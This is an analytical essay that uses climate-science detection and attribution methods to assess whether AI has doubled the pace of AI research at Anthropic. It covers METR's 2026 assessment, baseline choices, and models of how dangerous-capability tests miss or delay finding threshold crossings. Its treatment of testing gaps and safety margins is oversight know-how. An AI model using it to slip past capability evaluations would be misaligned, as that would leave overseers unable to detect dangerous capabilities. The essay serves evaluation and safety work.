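Suppose climate models predict that greenhouse gases should warm one region by 2 degrees and another by 1 degree. Scientists observe warming of 1.8 and 1.2 degrees. Natural variability has a variance of 1 in the first region and 0.25 in the second, and the regions vary independently.

Dividing each predicted change by its variance gives a weight of 2 for the first region and 4 for the second. The second region counts for more, even though it should warm less, because its temperature is steadier. The scaling factor is:

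b = (2 × 1.8 + 4 × 1.2) / (2 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 8.4 / 8 = 1.05

The estimate's standard error is 1/√8, or about 0.35, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 1.74. The interval excludes 0, so the scientists have detected a change. It includes 1, so the size of the change agrees with the prediction for greenhouse gases. If they had ignored the difference in noise and weighted by the pattern alone, the interval would have widened to 0.15 to 1.77.

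This still isn't good evidence that greenhouse gases were the cause. Suppose a rival cause would warm the first region by 2 degrees and the second by 1.2. Tested alone, it fits the observations slightly better than greenhouse gases do. The table also includes a rival with a very different pattern, which would warm the first region by 1 degree and cool the second by 1 degree.

| Causes in the regression | Scaling factor for greenhouse gases (95% interval) | Scaling factor for the rival (95% interval) |
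|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases only | 1.05 (0.36 to 1.74) | Not tested |
| Similar rival only | Not tested | 0.96 (0.33 to 1.59) |
| Greenhouse gases and similar rival | −0.6 (−8.3 to 7.1) | 1.5 (−5.4 to 8.4) |
| Greenhouse gases and different rival | 1.0 (0.27 to 1.73) | −0.2 (−1.12 to 0.72) |

When the regression includes two causes with similar patterns, the intervals become useless because almost any mixture of the two would fit. When the rival cause has a different pattern, scientists still detect the effect of greenhouse gases. They find no sign of the rival, and can rule out an effect of its predicted size because its interval stops at 0.72, below 1, the value that matches the prediction. The best way to separate causes with similar patterns is to find a third measurement for which their predictions differ.

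Real results can be harder to interpret. Li and Li's intervals for the human scaling factor lay entirely above 1 for both the globe and the Northern Hemisphere, which means the human effect was clearly present but larger than the models had predicted. They also detected a contribution from natural causes, so finding a human cause didn't rule out a natural one.

### Attributing a single event

Fingerprinting suits long trends, but people often want to know whether climate change caused a particular heatwave or flood. As Schmidt notes, a record such as the United Kingdom's first 40 °C day can't show a trend by itself. Because such an event might have happened without human influence, researchers estimate how much more likely human influence has made events of that kind.

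Let p1 be the probability of an event in today's climate and p0 its probability without human influence. The probability ratio is p1/p0, and the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p0/p1. If human influence has raised the yearly probability of a heatwave from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4 and the fraction is 0.75. Over a thousand years, we would expect 40 such heatwaves instead of 10, so three quarters of them would be extra, although nobody could identify which ones.

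Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen made one of the first estimates of this kind in *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (2004). They defined the event as a summer whose average temperature over a large part of Europe was above a level that only 2003 had exceeded since records began in 1851. They used simulations to compare the risk of such a summer with and without human influence. They concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk, which means an attributable fraction of at least one half.

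A model's estimate of a rare event is hard to check because the historical record contains few examples. Schmidt has no doubt that heatwaves have become more likely, but accepts that scientists may not know for some time whether the odds of a given rare event have risen five-fold or ten-fold. Similar results from different models, across many events, make the estimates more credible.

A company investigating the first serious cyberattack carried out with its model would be in a similar position. One attack can't establish a trend, but investigators could still ask how likely the attack would have been without the model. They would need a credible estimate of that probability, p0, and they have no simulations to produce one.

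### Disputes about the method

Every result depends on the noise estimate. In the two-region example, doubling the standard deviations would widen the interval to between −0.34 and 2.44, which would include zero, so the scientists could no longer claim to have detected a change. They can't estimate the noise reliably from observations alone, because temperature records are short and already contain human influence. An early application, *Detection of anthropogenic climate change using a fingerprint method*, used 134 years of measurements and two 1,000-year simulations. It put the probability that recent warming was natural below 5%, but warned that this figure depended on the level of natural variability, which was still uncertain.

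The choice of climate model can still matter. Sippel and colleagues (2021) found that the observed warming trend was only about twice the standard deviation in some models with high natural variability. In those models, natural variability was a highly unlikely but not completely implausible explanation for a substantial part of the warming, while in others the probability was extremely small.

Researchers respond by comparing many models and by estimating how far simulated variability differs from real variability. Li and Li found that models overstated natural variability in most of the regions they studied. Overstating it makes intervals too wide, which is more likely to hide a real change than to produce a false one. But Li and Li also point out that common methods ignore the uncertainty in the variability estimate itself, which makes intervals too narrow. The main finding has held after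 such corrections. In *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect*, Li, Wang and colleagues used a different estimation method and again found that people had warmed the planet.

*Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting* (Allen and Tett, 1999) introduced the standard check on the noise estimate. After the regression, researchers compare the differences that the patterns leave unexplained with the variability in control runs. In the two-region example, these differences are −0.3 and 0.15 degrees. Squaring each one, dividing it by its variance and adding the results gives 0.18. Chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the regression passes easily.

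In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick argued that passing this check means little. Allen and Tett had claimed that their method met the conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which a regression gives unbiased estimates with the least possible variance. He objected that they had left out a crucial condition, that the errors must be unrelated to the expected patterns. If researchers omit a cause whose pattern resembles that of one they include, their estimate will be biased, and the check may not reveal it. He added that Allen and Tett had never stated precisely which hypothesis the check tests or proved how its results should be distributed. He also objected to estimating the noise from models that already assume a strong greenhouse effect.

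Statisticians who later reviewed the method concluded that it would remain valid despite much of this criticism if the control runs were independent of the observations and gave a consistent estimate of real variability, meaning one that approaches the true value as data accumulate. If the estimate is not consistent, the scaling factors remain unbiased under routine conditions but are no longer the most precise available. The reviewers considered the check valid for the narrower purpose of comparing simulated with real variability.

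McKitrick is right that the check can't rule out a missing cause. The two-region regression passed it even though a similar rival fitted the observations slightly better. But this doesn't show that estimates of human warming are wrong. Scientists have to rule out missing causes through physics and measurements of the sun, volcanoes and other influences. One of the method's usual assumptions, according to climate scientist Francis Zwiers, is that researchers have identified the key causes.

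The check can also reject a correct regression. Li and Li tested a new version on simulated data for which the regression was correct. When they had to estimate how far model variability differed from real variability, the check rejected about 15% of these regressions instead of the intended 5%. On real data, it found mild problems for the globe and other large areas but none for three smaller parts of North America. Their finding that models understate the human effect globally therefore deserves some caution.

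Another objection is that any two quantities that rise over time can appear related even if neither affects the other, which statisticians call spurious regression. *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?* (Cummins, Stephenson and Stott, 2022) concluded that this was very unlikely for global temperature. It showed that fingerprinting gives reliable estimates under its standard assumptions, and found no evidence against those assumptions in the temperature record and simulations from 13 climate models. The same objection applies to comparisons of AI trends, since test scores, computing power and spending on AI have risen together.

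Another problem with event attribution is that researchers usually choose an event after it has happened. If they watch 100 independent regions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a once-in-a-century event in any given year. They can also choose the area, duration and threshold that make the event look most extraordinary. For example, if temperatures follow a bell curve and warming moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation, the probability of exceeding the old average by two standard deviations rises seven-fold, while the probability of exceeding it by three rises 17-fold.

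Researchers can limit their freedom in choosing and defining events by setting rules beforehand. World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes rapid studies of extreme weather, selects events mainly by how many people they kill or affect. Reporting results for several definitions of an event shows how much the choice of definition matters. But the events researchers study are still not a representative sample, so the average ratio in published studies isn't the average effect of climate change on all weather.

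### What the method needs

Fingerprinting requires a stable measure, a known noise level, a distinct pattern for each possible cause and a credible baseline. AI data usually meet none of these requirements.

Weather stations and instruments have changed, but scientists can compare old and new readings to correct the record. AI tests saturate too quickly to provide a long record, and METR's estimates for the same models shifted when it changed its set of tasks.

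Researchers also have no equivalent of a control run, which would be a long record of AI progress under constant conditions. METR's intervals reflect its limited sample of tasks but don't show how much the pace of progress would vary by luck, for example because one company's training run went unusually well. There are too few leading models to estimate that variation reliably, and many are successive versions from the same companies.

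The requirement that each cause leave a distinct pattern may be the hardest to meet. More computing power, better training methods, additional researchers and help from AI all tend to raise the same scores, often at the same time, like the two similar causes that the regression in the example could not separate. Researchers might look for measurements that the causes should affect differently. For instance, if AI help is responsible, work limited by programming should speed up more than work limited by chip supply.

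Credible baselines are also scarce. To assess whether a climate signal has emerged, the IPCC usually compares it with a period of at least 20 years, far longer than companies have been building large language models. Attribution also requires estimating what would have happened without the cause. Any figure for how much AI has accelerated AI development depends on such an estimate, and no accepted theory provides one.

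AI researchers have one major advantage in that they can run controlled experiments like the Active Site trial, which isolate the effect of AI without a model of the other causes. Companies could run similar trials with their own researchers. But such a trial measures the effect on particular people and tasks, so researchers would still need more evidence to estimate how much that effect speeds up a whole company or field.

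## Recognizing a crossing late or by forecast

Climate scientists established long ago that people are warming the planet, but they still can't be sure whether warming has passed 1.5 °C, the lower limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. This is partly because of measurement error and partly because governments never agreed on how to measure the limit. The most widely used method can confirm a crossing only about ten years after it happens. AI developers face a similar but shorter delay, because new models keep improving while testers work out what the last one could do.

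### A limit without an agreed measure

The University of Leeds' *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming* points out that there is no formally agreed way to define the current level of warming under the Paris Agreement. The agreement's temperature goal covers only human-caused warming, and governments have clarified that it "is assessed over a period of decades", according to Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025) in *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within …*. This leaves open how many decades to use and which year in the period counts as the crossing.

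The IPCC dates the crossing of 1.5 °C of global warming to the midpoint of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds that level. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) uses the same definition. If that period were 2021 to 2040, the world would have crossed the limit around the end of 2030, but nobody could confirm it until the end of 2040. In a University of Exeter statement, Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the university and the UK Met Office, called this "a decade of otherwise preventable delay".

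A single year's temperature can be compared with a threshold immediately, but that year may be unusually hot or cold. The year 2024 was the first above 1.5 °C of warming, at about 1.55 °C in the combined data that Bevacqua and colleagues cite. Some of that heat was temporary. 2024 was about 0.15 °C warmer than the best estimate of human-caused warming, and 2025 was cooler, at about 1.39 °C.

A longer average reduces the noise but adds delay. Suppose the world warms by 0.027 °C a year, roughly the present rate, and single years vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If the years vary independently, averaging n of them divides the random error by √n. But the average describes the middle of the period, (n − 1)/2 years before the latest year.

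| Years averaged | Random error (standard deviation) | Delay | Warming during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 °C | None | None |
| 5 | 0.04 °C | 2 years | 0.05 °C |
| 10 | 0.03 °C | 4.5 years | 0.12 °C |
| 20 | 0.02 °C | 9.5 years | 0.26 °C |

Of these four, the five-year average gives the best idea of today's temperature. The 20-year average is precise, but it describes an earlier, cooler climate. Scientists could correct it by adding the 0.26 °C of warming it leaves out, but that assumes the recent trend has continued, which is a kind of forecast.

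### Forecasting the missing decade

In 2023, Betts and colleagues proposed averaging the last ten years of observations with a forecast for the next ten, so that the present falls in the middle. *Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, 2024) compares the years in which different indicators showed the world passing 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 °C of warming, to see how each indicator would have performed in the past.

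The decade from 2016 to 2025 was about 1.26 °C warmer than the pre-industrial period. If the next decade is 0.27 °C warmer still, it will average 1.53 °C, and the 20-year average will be about 1.40 °C. The present rate of human-caused warming is plausibly between about 0.2 and 0.4 °C per decade, which would put the 20-year average between 1.36 and 1.46 °C, a difference equal to nearly four years of warming at the present rate. Averaging an observed decade with a forecast one therefore replaces a ten-year wait with an uncertainty of a few years.

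Someone must also choose the climate models and assumed future emissions that go into the forecast. Cannon (2025) warns in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach …* that the estimated date of the crossing could be biased if something outside the models changes the climate. Half of the average consists of observations, so an error of 0.1 °C in the forecast moves the result by only 0.05 °C.

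Scientists can also use fingerprinting and related methods to estimate how much warming people have caused so far. The latest estimate is 1.37 °C for 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C. At the present rate, human-caused warming would reach 1.5 °C around 2030. SciDev.Net's *World on track to breach 1.5C target by 2030* (2026) reports a similar date from Copernicus, the European Union's climate service. In 2026 scientists were still using several definitions.

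### What the first exceedance implies

Two papers published together in 2025 address what a short spell above 1.5 °C implies about the long-term average. Bevacqua and colleagues found that, for every warming level they checked from 0.6 to 1.0 °C, the first single year above that level fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it. In climate simulations for 1.5 °C, this happened about 99% of the time on average without very sharp emissions cuts, and about 75% of the time with them.

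The world may not have crossed the limit yet. If 2024 were the first year of the 20-year period, the midpoint would not come until about 2034.

Cannon's result suggests an earlier date. June 2024 was the twelfth month in a row at or above 1.5 °C, and in simulations, long-term warming usually passes the limit well before the first such run. But the simulations may leave out causes of the recent heat. Cannon mentions the 2022 Tonga eruption, which put water vapour into the upper atmosphere, and 2020 shipping rules that reduced the ship tracks that reflect sunlight. If these had a large effect, the run of hot months came earlier relative to long-term warming than it does in simulations, and long-term warming may not have reached the limit yet.

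The estimate of 1.37 °C for human-caused warming favours a later crossing, although its range is too wide to rule out an earlier one. Eos' *We're about to reach the Paris Agreement limit, if we haven't already* reports that the researchers stressed that neither paper had shown a breach.

Institutions could also wait until measurements have exceeded the threshold several times. *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds* (Jackson, Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) found that, under current policies, three individual years above 1.5 °C would make it very likely that human-caused warming had reached that level. A single year above 1.5 °C could come up to 12 years before human-caused warming does.

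The world is about to record its second year above 1.5 °C. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) put average warming for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C. A strengthening El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, then added more heat. By November, Copernicus considered it virtually certain that the whole year would exceed 1.5 °C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). If 2027 also exceeds 1.5 °C, it will be the third year to do so. But the same El Niño might add heat to both 2026 and 2027, which would make them weaker evidence than two unrelated hot years.

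How informative a first exceedance is depends on the trend and the noise. In an idealized experiment, Bevacqua and colleagues found that the first year above a temperature threshold is a more reliable sign that the long-term average will soon cross it when the trend is fast and the variations are small. When the trend is slow, an unusually hot year can come long before the average catches up. AI capabilities are improving quickly, which makes an early high score more informative, but many AI tests are also noisy, which makes it less so.

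### How gaps in testing delay a finding

AI testers can also be late because they don't have the right test when a model crosses a threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

One analysis puts all dangers on a single scale, from mild to severe, and assumes that each test looks for a particular level. It also assumes that a model always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms. The model may also fail tests below that level, for example because a test is badly designed. Testers take the highest level they detect as their estimate, so they can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it.

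Let y* be the threshold, y the AI system's true level and k the sensitivity of the tests, which for now is the same at every level. The chance that testers have found the crossing is:

P(found) = 1 − exp(−k(y − y*))

Only tests that fall between the threshold and the system's true capability level can reveal a crossing. That gap is zero at the moment of crossing, so in this model testers always find out afterwards. The average delay is roughly 1/k, measured in units of progress. If progress speeds up, testers using the same tests notice the crossing sooner in calendar time, but the system is just as far past the threshold when they do.

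In one illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems advance by one unit per time step. The average delay was 0.5 steps with strong testing (k = 2) and 1.5 steps with tests a quarter as sensitive (k = 0.5). With the weaker tests, testers had just under a 10% chance of still having missed the crossing when danger reached 10.

Bova and colleagues then assumed that testers lacked the resources to build good tests for severe dangers, and cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 10% with strong testing below that level and 40% with weak testing. Yet the average delay in the weak case fell to 1.27 steps, because it counts only the crossings that testers eventually found. A company that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings could likewise overlook the crossings they had missed.

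The position of the threshold matters a great deal in this scenario. Applying the formula separately below and above level 6 gives the following chances of missing a crossing altogether:

| Threshold | Strong testing below level 6 | Weak testing below level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 5 | 9% | 41% |
| 8 | 82% | 82% |

When a threshold is lower, a test can reveal the crossing at more levels. Testers usually miss a threshold at 8, even if their tests for milder dangers are excellent.

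The tests' sensitivity depends on how much testers invest in them. The model assumes that similar resources produce similar sensitivity at any capability level. Bova and colleagues simulated a competitive market in which companies spend less and less on new tests as AI improves. Early tests kept the estimates accurate for a while, but AI systems then outgrew them, and the error increased suddenly just past the threshold. Good results at lower levels did not predict this increase.

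They advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the ability of current models and harder tests for more severe dangers. If testers build only tests near the current frontier, their errors accumulate, because they use each underestimate to decide how hard the next tests should be. Testers who build only tests at the threshold can't see how quickly models are approaching it, and may cut spending because nothing seems to be happening. Starting late makes both problems worse, since testers have less time to build tests and know less about the trend.

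The advice is plausible, but the numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they left a real case study for later because the sensitivity of existing tests is hard to infer. The assumption of no false alarms is especially important. If a company runs 50 independent tests and each has a 2% chance of wrongly signalling danger, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The highest result is then a poor estimate, and testers have to check it before relying on it.

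### Safety margins and early-warning levels

Even a company with a perfect test needs time to run it and review the result. If ability doubles every D months and the finding takes L months, ability grows in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reported for the longest software tasks, it grows by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, during three months of testing and review. If the threshold were the ability to complete 40-hour tasks, the newest models could complete tasks of about 67 hours by the time the review ended.

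| Total delay | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The model under review does not improve by itself during those months, although people may find better ways to use it. The growth comes mainly from newer models, which the company may already be training or using internally. Delays are longer if a company tests only at intervals. If it tests every three months, a crossing just after one round goes unnoticed until the next. Another three months for testing and review brings the total delay to six months.

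A company can allow for this by acting at an early-warning level below the real threshold. The distance between the two is its safety margin. If the safeguards take another S months to build, the warning level should be no higher than:

threshold / 2^((L + S)/D)

Suppose a company needs three months to establish that a model has crossed a threshold and six more to put safeguards in place, while the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. That length would grow about 4.8-fold over the nine months, so for a 40-hour threshold, the company should start preparing when models can complete tasks of about 8.4 hours. If its tests might understate ability by a factor of two, it should start at 4.2 hours.

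A fixed margin becomes too small if progress speeds up. A margin of 4.8 times covers nine months when ability doubles every four months, but less than seven when it doubles every three. The safeguards would then arrive more than two months late. A larger margin protects against this, but it means acting earlier than necessary if progress slows.

The calculation also requires an ability measurable on a numerical scale, such as hours of work, though that scale is crude. Nobody knows what a fifth of "meaningful" help to a novice would look like. For a biology threshold, a company therefore has to choose an easier task as its warning level and argue that models will master it well before the dangerous one. This helps explain why Anthropic couldn't settle how large its old safety buffer should be.

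### Choosing between noise, delay and forecasts

Climate scientists have to wait for more years of data to reduce the noise in their average, but AI testers can often reduce noise immediately by running more tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is about 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. Another month of testing would be worth the delay if it could narrow that interval substantially, since ability would grow by a factor of only about 1.2 in that time. But METR mainly lacked long tasks, which take time and money to build.

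Averaging over successive models would be a poor way to reduce this noise. If a company releases a model every three months, an average of the last four describes the state of AI four and a half months before the latest release. If capability doubles every four months, the latest model would be about 2.2 times as capable as that average. Averaging also makes less sense for AI than for temperature, because a hot year can be a fluke, while a model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions has shown it can do so. Testers should repeat the test to rule out a mistake, but they don't have to wait for the average to cross the threshold.

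Forecasts can cover the remaining delay if they don't look too far ahead. If ability doubles every three to five months, it will grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 over the next three months and by a factor of 5.3 to 16 over a year. A company can reasonably use the trend to allow for the length of its own review, but a finding based on models a year away would depend mostly on the assumed growth rate.

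Forecasts also give more discretion to whoever makes them, and an AI developer's forecast may depend on private information about its next models. This matters when a company bases a determination on expected progress, as Anthropic did in November 2026. But people can check AI forecasts sooner than climate forecasts. If a company publishes the doubling time it assumed, outsiders can compare it with the next few models within months, while climate scientists must wait a decade to check a ten-year forecast.

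## Whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic

The threshold that Anthropic declared met in November 2026 describes how fast AI models are improving and why, whereas most capability thresholds describe what a model can do. Applying it requires showing both that progress has sped up and that AI is responsible, which makes it the closest AI equivalent of the detection and attribution problems in climate science.

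### A threshold about speed

Anthropic calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the July 2026 version as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

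The first condition includes progress that Anthropic only expects, so the company can declare the threshold crossed based on a forecast. The second condition is easy to meet, because an explanation can be plausible without being the most likely one.

The first condition compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, not with what the pace would be now without AI. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, now gain 20, and would gain 12 without AI because the company has also hired more people. Progress is twice as fast as before, but AI has made it only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. People who ask whether AI has "doubled the pace" often don't specify which comparison they mean.

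### From August to November

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

Anthropic addressed that possibility in its next risk report, published on August 14. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models had saturated its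 best task-based tests.

Anthropic's estimates then rose. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanied the model in late September. In the card for a smaller Haiku model, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On October 26, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Cotra noted that by the first week of November, the prospectus said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and a review of the August risk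 report. In the review, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, largely because of the progress it expected.

If the threshold had been crossed by July 15, the declaration came almost four months late. With progress twice as fast, that delay is equivalent to about eight months at the old pace.

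### What METR measured

METR had far better access for this assessment than for its usual tests of new models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, staff numbers, use of AI and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

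The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Epoch AI designed the original index to compare models that took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* measures how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. Fitting this curve to many models and tests at once puts them all on one scale. When models saturate one test, harder tests can extend the scale upwards.

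METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

If the interval captures the relevant noise, METR detected an acceleration in the climate scientists' sense, because the interval excludes 1. But the interval also includes 2, so the measurement can't establish that progress has doubled. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a ratio scale, the true factor has about a 40% chance of being above 2. That calculation leaves out the uncertainty about how to analyse the data. When METR varied its methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

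Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the finding as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" but omitted the range and the limitation to well-specified tasks. The limitation matters because the threshold concerns overall capabilities, and models do worse on messy work. Kinniment and colleagues warned two weeks later that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

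### The choice of baseline

A small change in the baseline can move the result across the doubling threshold. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives METR's recent trend as 29 points a year. A factor of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15.3 points a year. If the earlier pace had been 14.5 points, the factor would have been exactly 2.

Anthropic had previously fitted a trend of about 13.6 points a year to eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. A rate of 29 points a year would be 2.1 times as fast. The two figures may not be on exactly the same scale, and Opus 4.6 came out after METR's baseline period ended. Still, a difference of less than two points a year is small for trends based on so few models.

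The policy specifies the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and neither figure is quite that. METR's baseline is the average over 19 months. If Anthropic improved its models faster than that average for a long period, say at 18 points a year, the factor falls to 1.6. But programmers were already using AI in 2025. If it had noticeably sped up research by then, the pace without much AI help was lower than METR's baseline, and the factor is higher. The policy's wording doesn't settle how long a pace has to last to be "sustained", or how much AI can contribute before a period no longer qualifies.

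The choice of companies matters even more. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so part of the apparent acceleration would be the scores catching up with what its models could already do. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to such tests than other companies do, in which case the Anthropic-only figure could be the better guide.

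Any factor of this kind also relies on a point representing the same gain in capability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Unlike a degree of warming, which is a physical quantity, a point on a capabilities index comes from a statistical model of test scores. If recent points are easier to gain than older ones, some of the measured acceleration comes from the scale rather than from faster progress. This is a real possibility, because Fithian found that equal increases in a different measure, time horizon, can represent different gains in capability.

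### One large jump or faster progress

Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger class of model, scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored about one point above that trend, which is within the margin of error. This pattern would fit a single jump when Anthropic moved to a larger model, with no change in the underlying pace of progress.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could make this case, but argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule it out. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart for several subsets of models, agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

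A jump raises the average pace only for the period that contains it. If the underlying pace stayed at 15 points a year and a jump added 6 points, the gain would be 21 points in the year of the jump and 15 again the year after.

| What happened | Pace in the year of the jump | Pace in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| A jump, with no change in slope | 1.4 times the old pace | The old pace |
| A jump, with a slope 1.63 times as steep | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
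| No jump, with a slope twice as steep | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

The last two explanations predict almost the same gain in the first year. An observer with only one year of data might reasonably declare that the pace of progress had doubled, although under one of the explanations it would soon fall back below the threshold. Data from more models would help to separate them, but some of METR's extra points add little. dprkay thinks two of the internal models are different versions of public ones. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks' progress at the recent pace, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

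### OpenAI's earlier acceleration

A company can also double its pace without any help from AI systems that do research. OpenAI seems to have done so in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress on three of the four measures it examined sped up around the time these reasoning models arrived. The fourth showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get few attempts and no outside tools on it, though it also had only about a year of data from before the models arrived.

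nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same event, arriving later. The slope of the overall frontier roughly doubled in the middle or second half of 2024, but almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Few people credited coding agents with the first acceleration, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Nor has the industry's pace doubled twice, as one might expect if AI help had been added to the gain from reasoning.

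This could also explain why METR's factor falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. By October 2025 the other companies' models would already have benefited from reasoning training for a year, so the industry's baseline was faster than Anthropic's.

The argument is a serious problem for attributing a doubling at Anthropic to automated research. AI research has no control run, but OpenAI is at least one example of a company whose pace doubled for other reasons. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of automation than it would be if every company had progressed steadily until AI began to do research.

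The timing gives nostalgebraist some support. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The faster trend had already begun in October 2025, so AI-led research is unlikely to have started it, although Claude could have sped up programming before it led any projects.

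METR concluded that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, while AI accounted for most of the acceleration that remained a year later. Cotra explains how both could be true. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so a company can't rely on a better training method forever. To stay at the faster pace, Anthropic would have needed its research effort to grow faster than before, and AI could have supplied the additional effort.

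If reasoning training caused the acceleration, Anthropic's slope should stay roughly constant after the change, as OpenAI's did. If AI researchers are the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the models improve, and other companies with similar models should accelerate too. A year of noisy scores from one company isn't yet enough to tell which is happening.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

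METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the total speedup is a factor of 2, and each cause multiplies the pace, AI's 80% share is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

This is below 2, so METR's estimates don't contradict what Anthropic wrote in August. Progress could be twice as fast as in the past, which is what the threshold requires, even if it were less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

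Even so, 1.7 was far more than most forecasters had expected. The most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 during the year. Their surprise is a reason to treat the estimate with some suspicion, but it could equally mean that their models were wrong, and none of these forecasters had the data that METR saw.

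Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She thinks METR's estimated factor of about two meets the first condition, and its judgement that AI was the main cause meets the second. Her reading is reasonable given the central estimates, especially since the second condition requires only plausibility. The full range of estimates supports it less well, since 1.9 is slightly below a doubling and METR's other methods gave estimates as low as 1.1.

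Cotra also works out how much faster AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods, known as software progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. Let q be the contribution of training compute to earlier progress, divided by that of software. Software progress would then have to speed up by:

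2 + q

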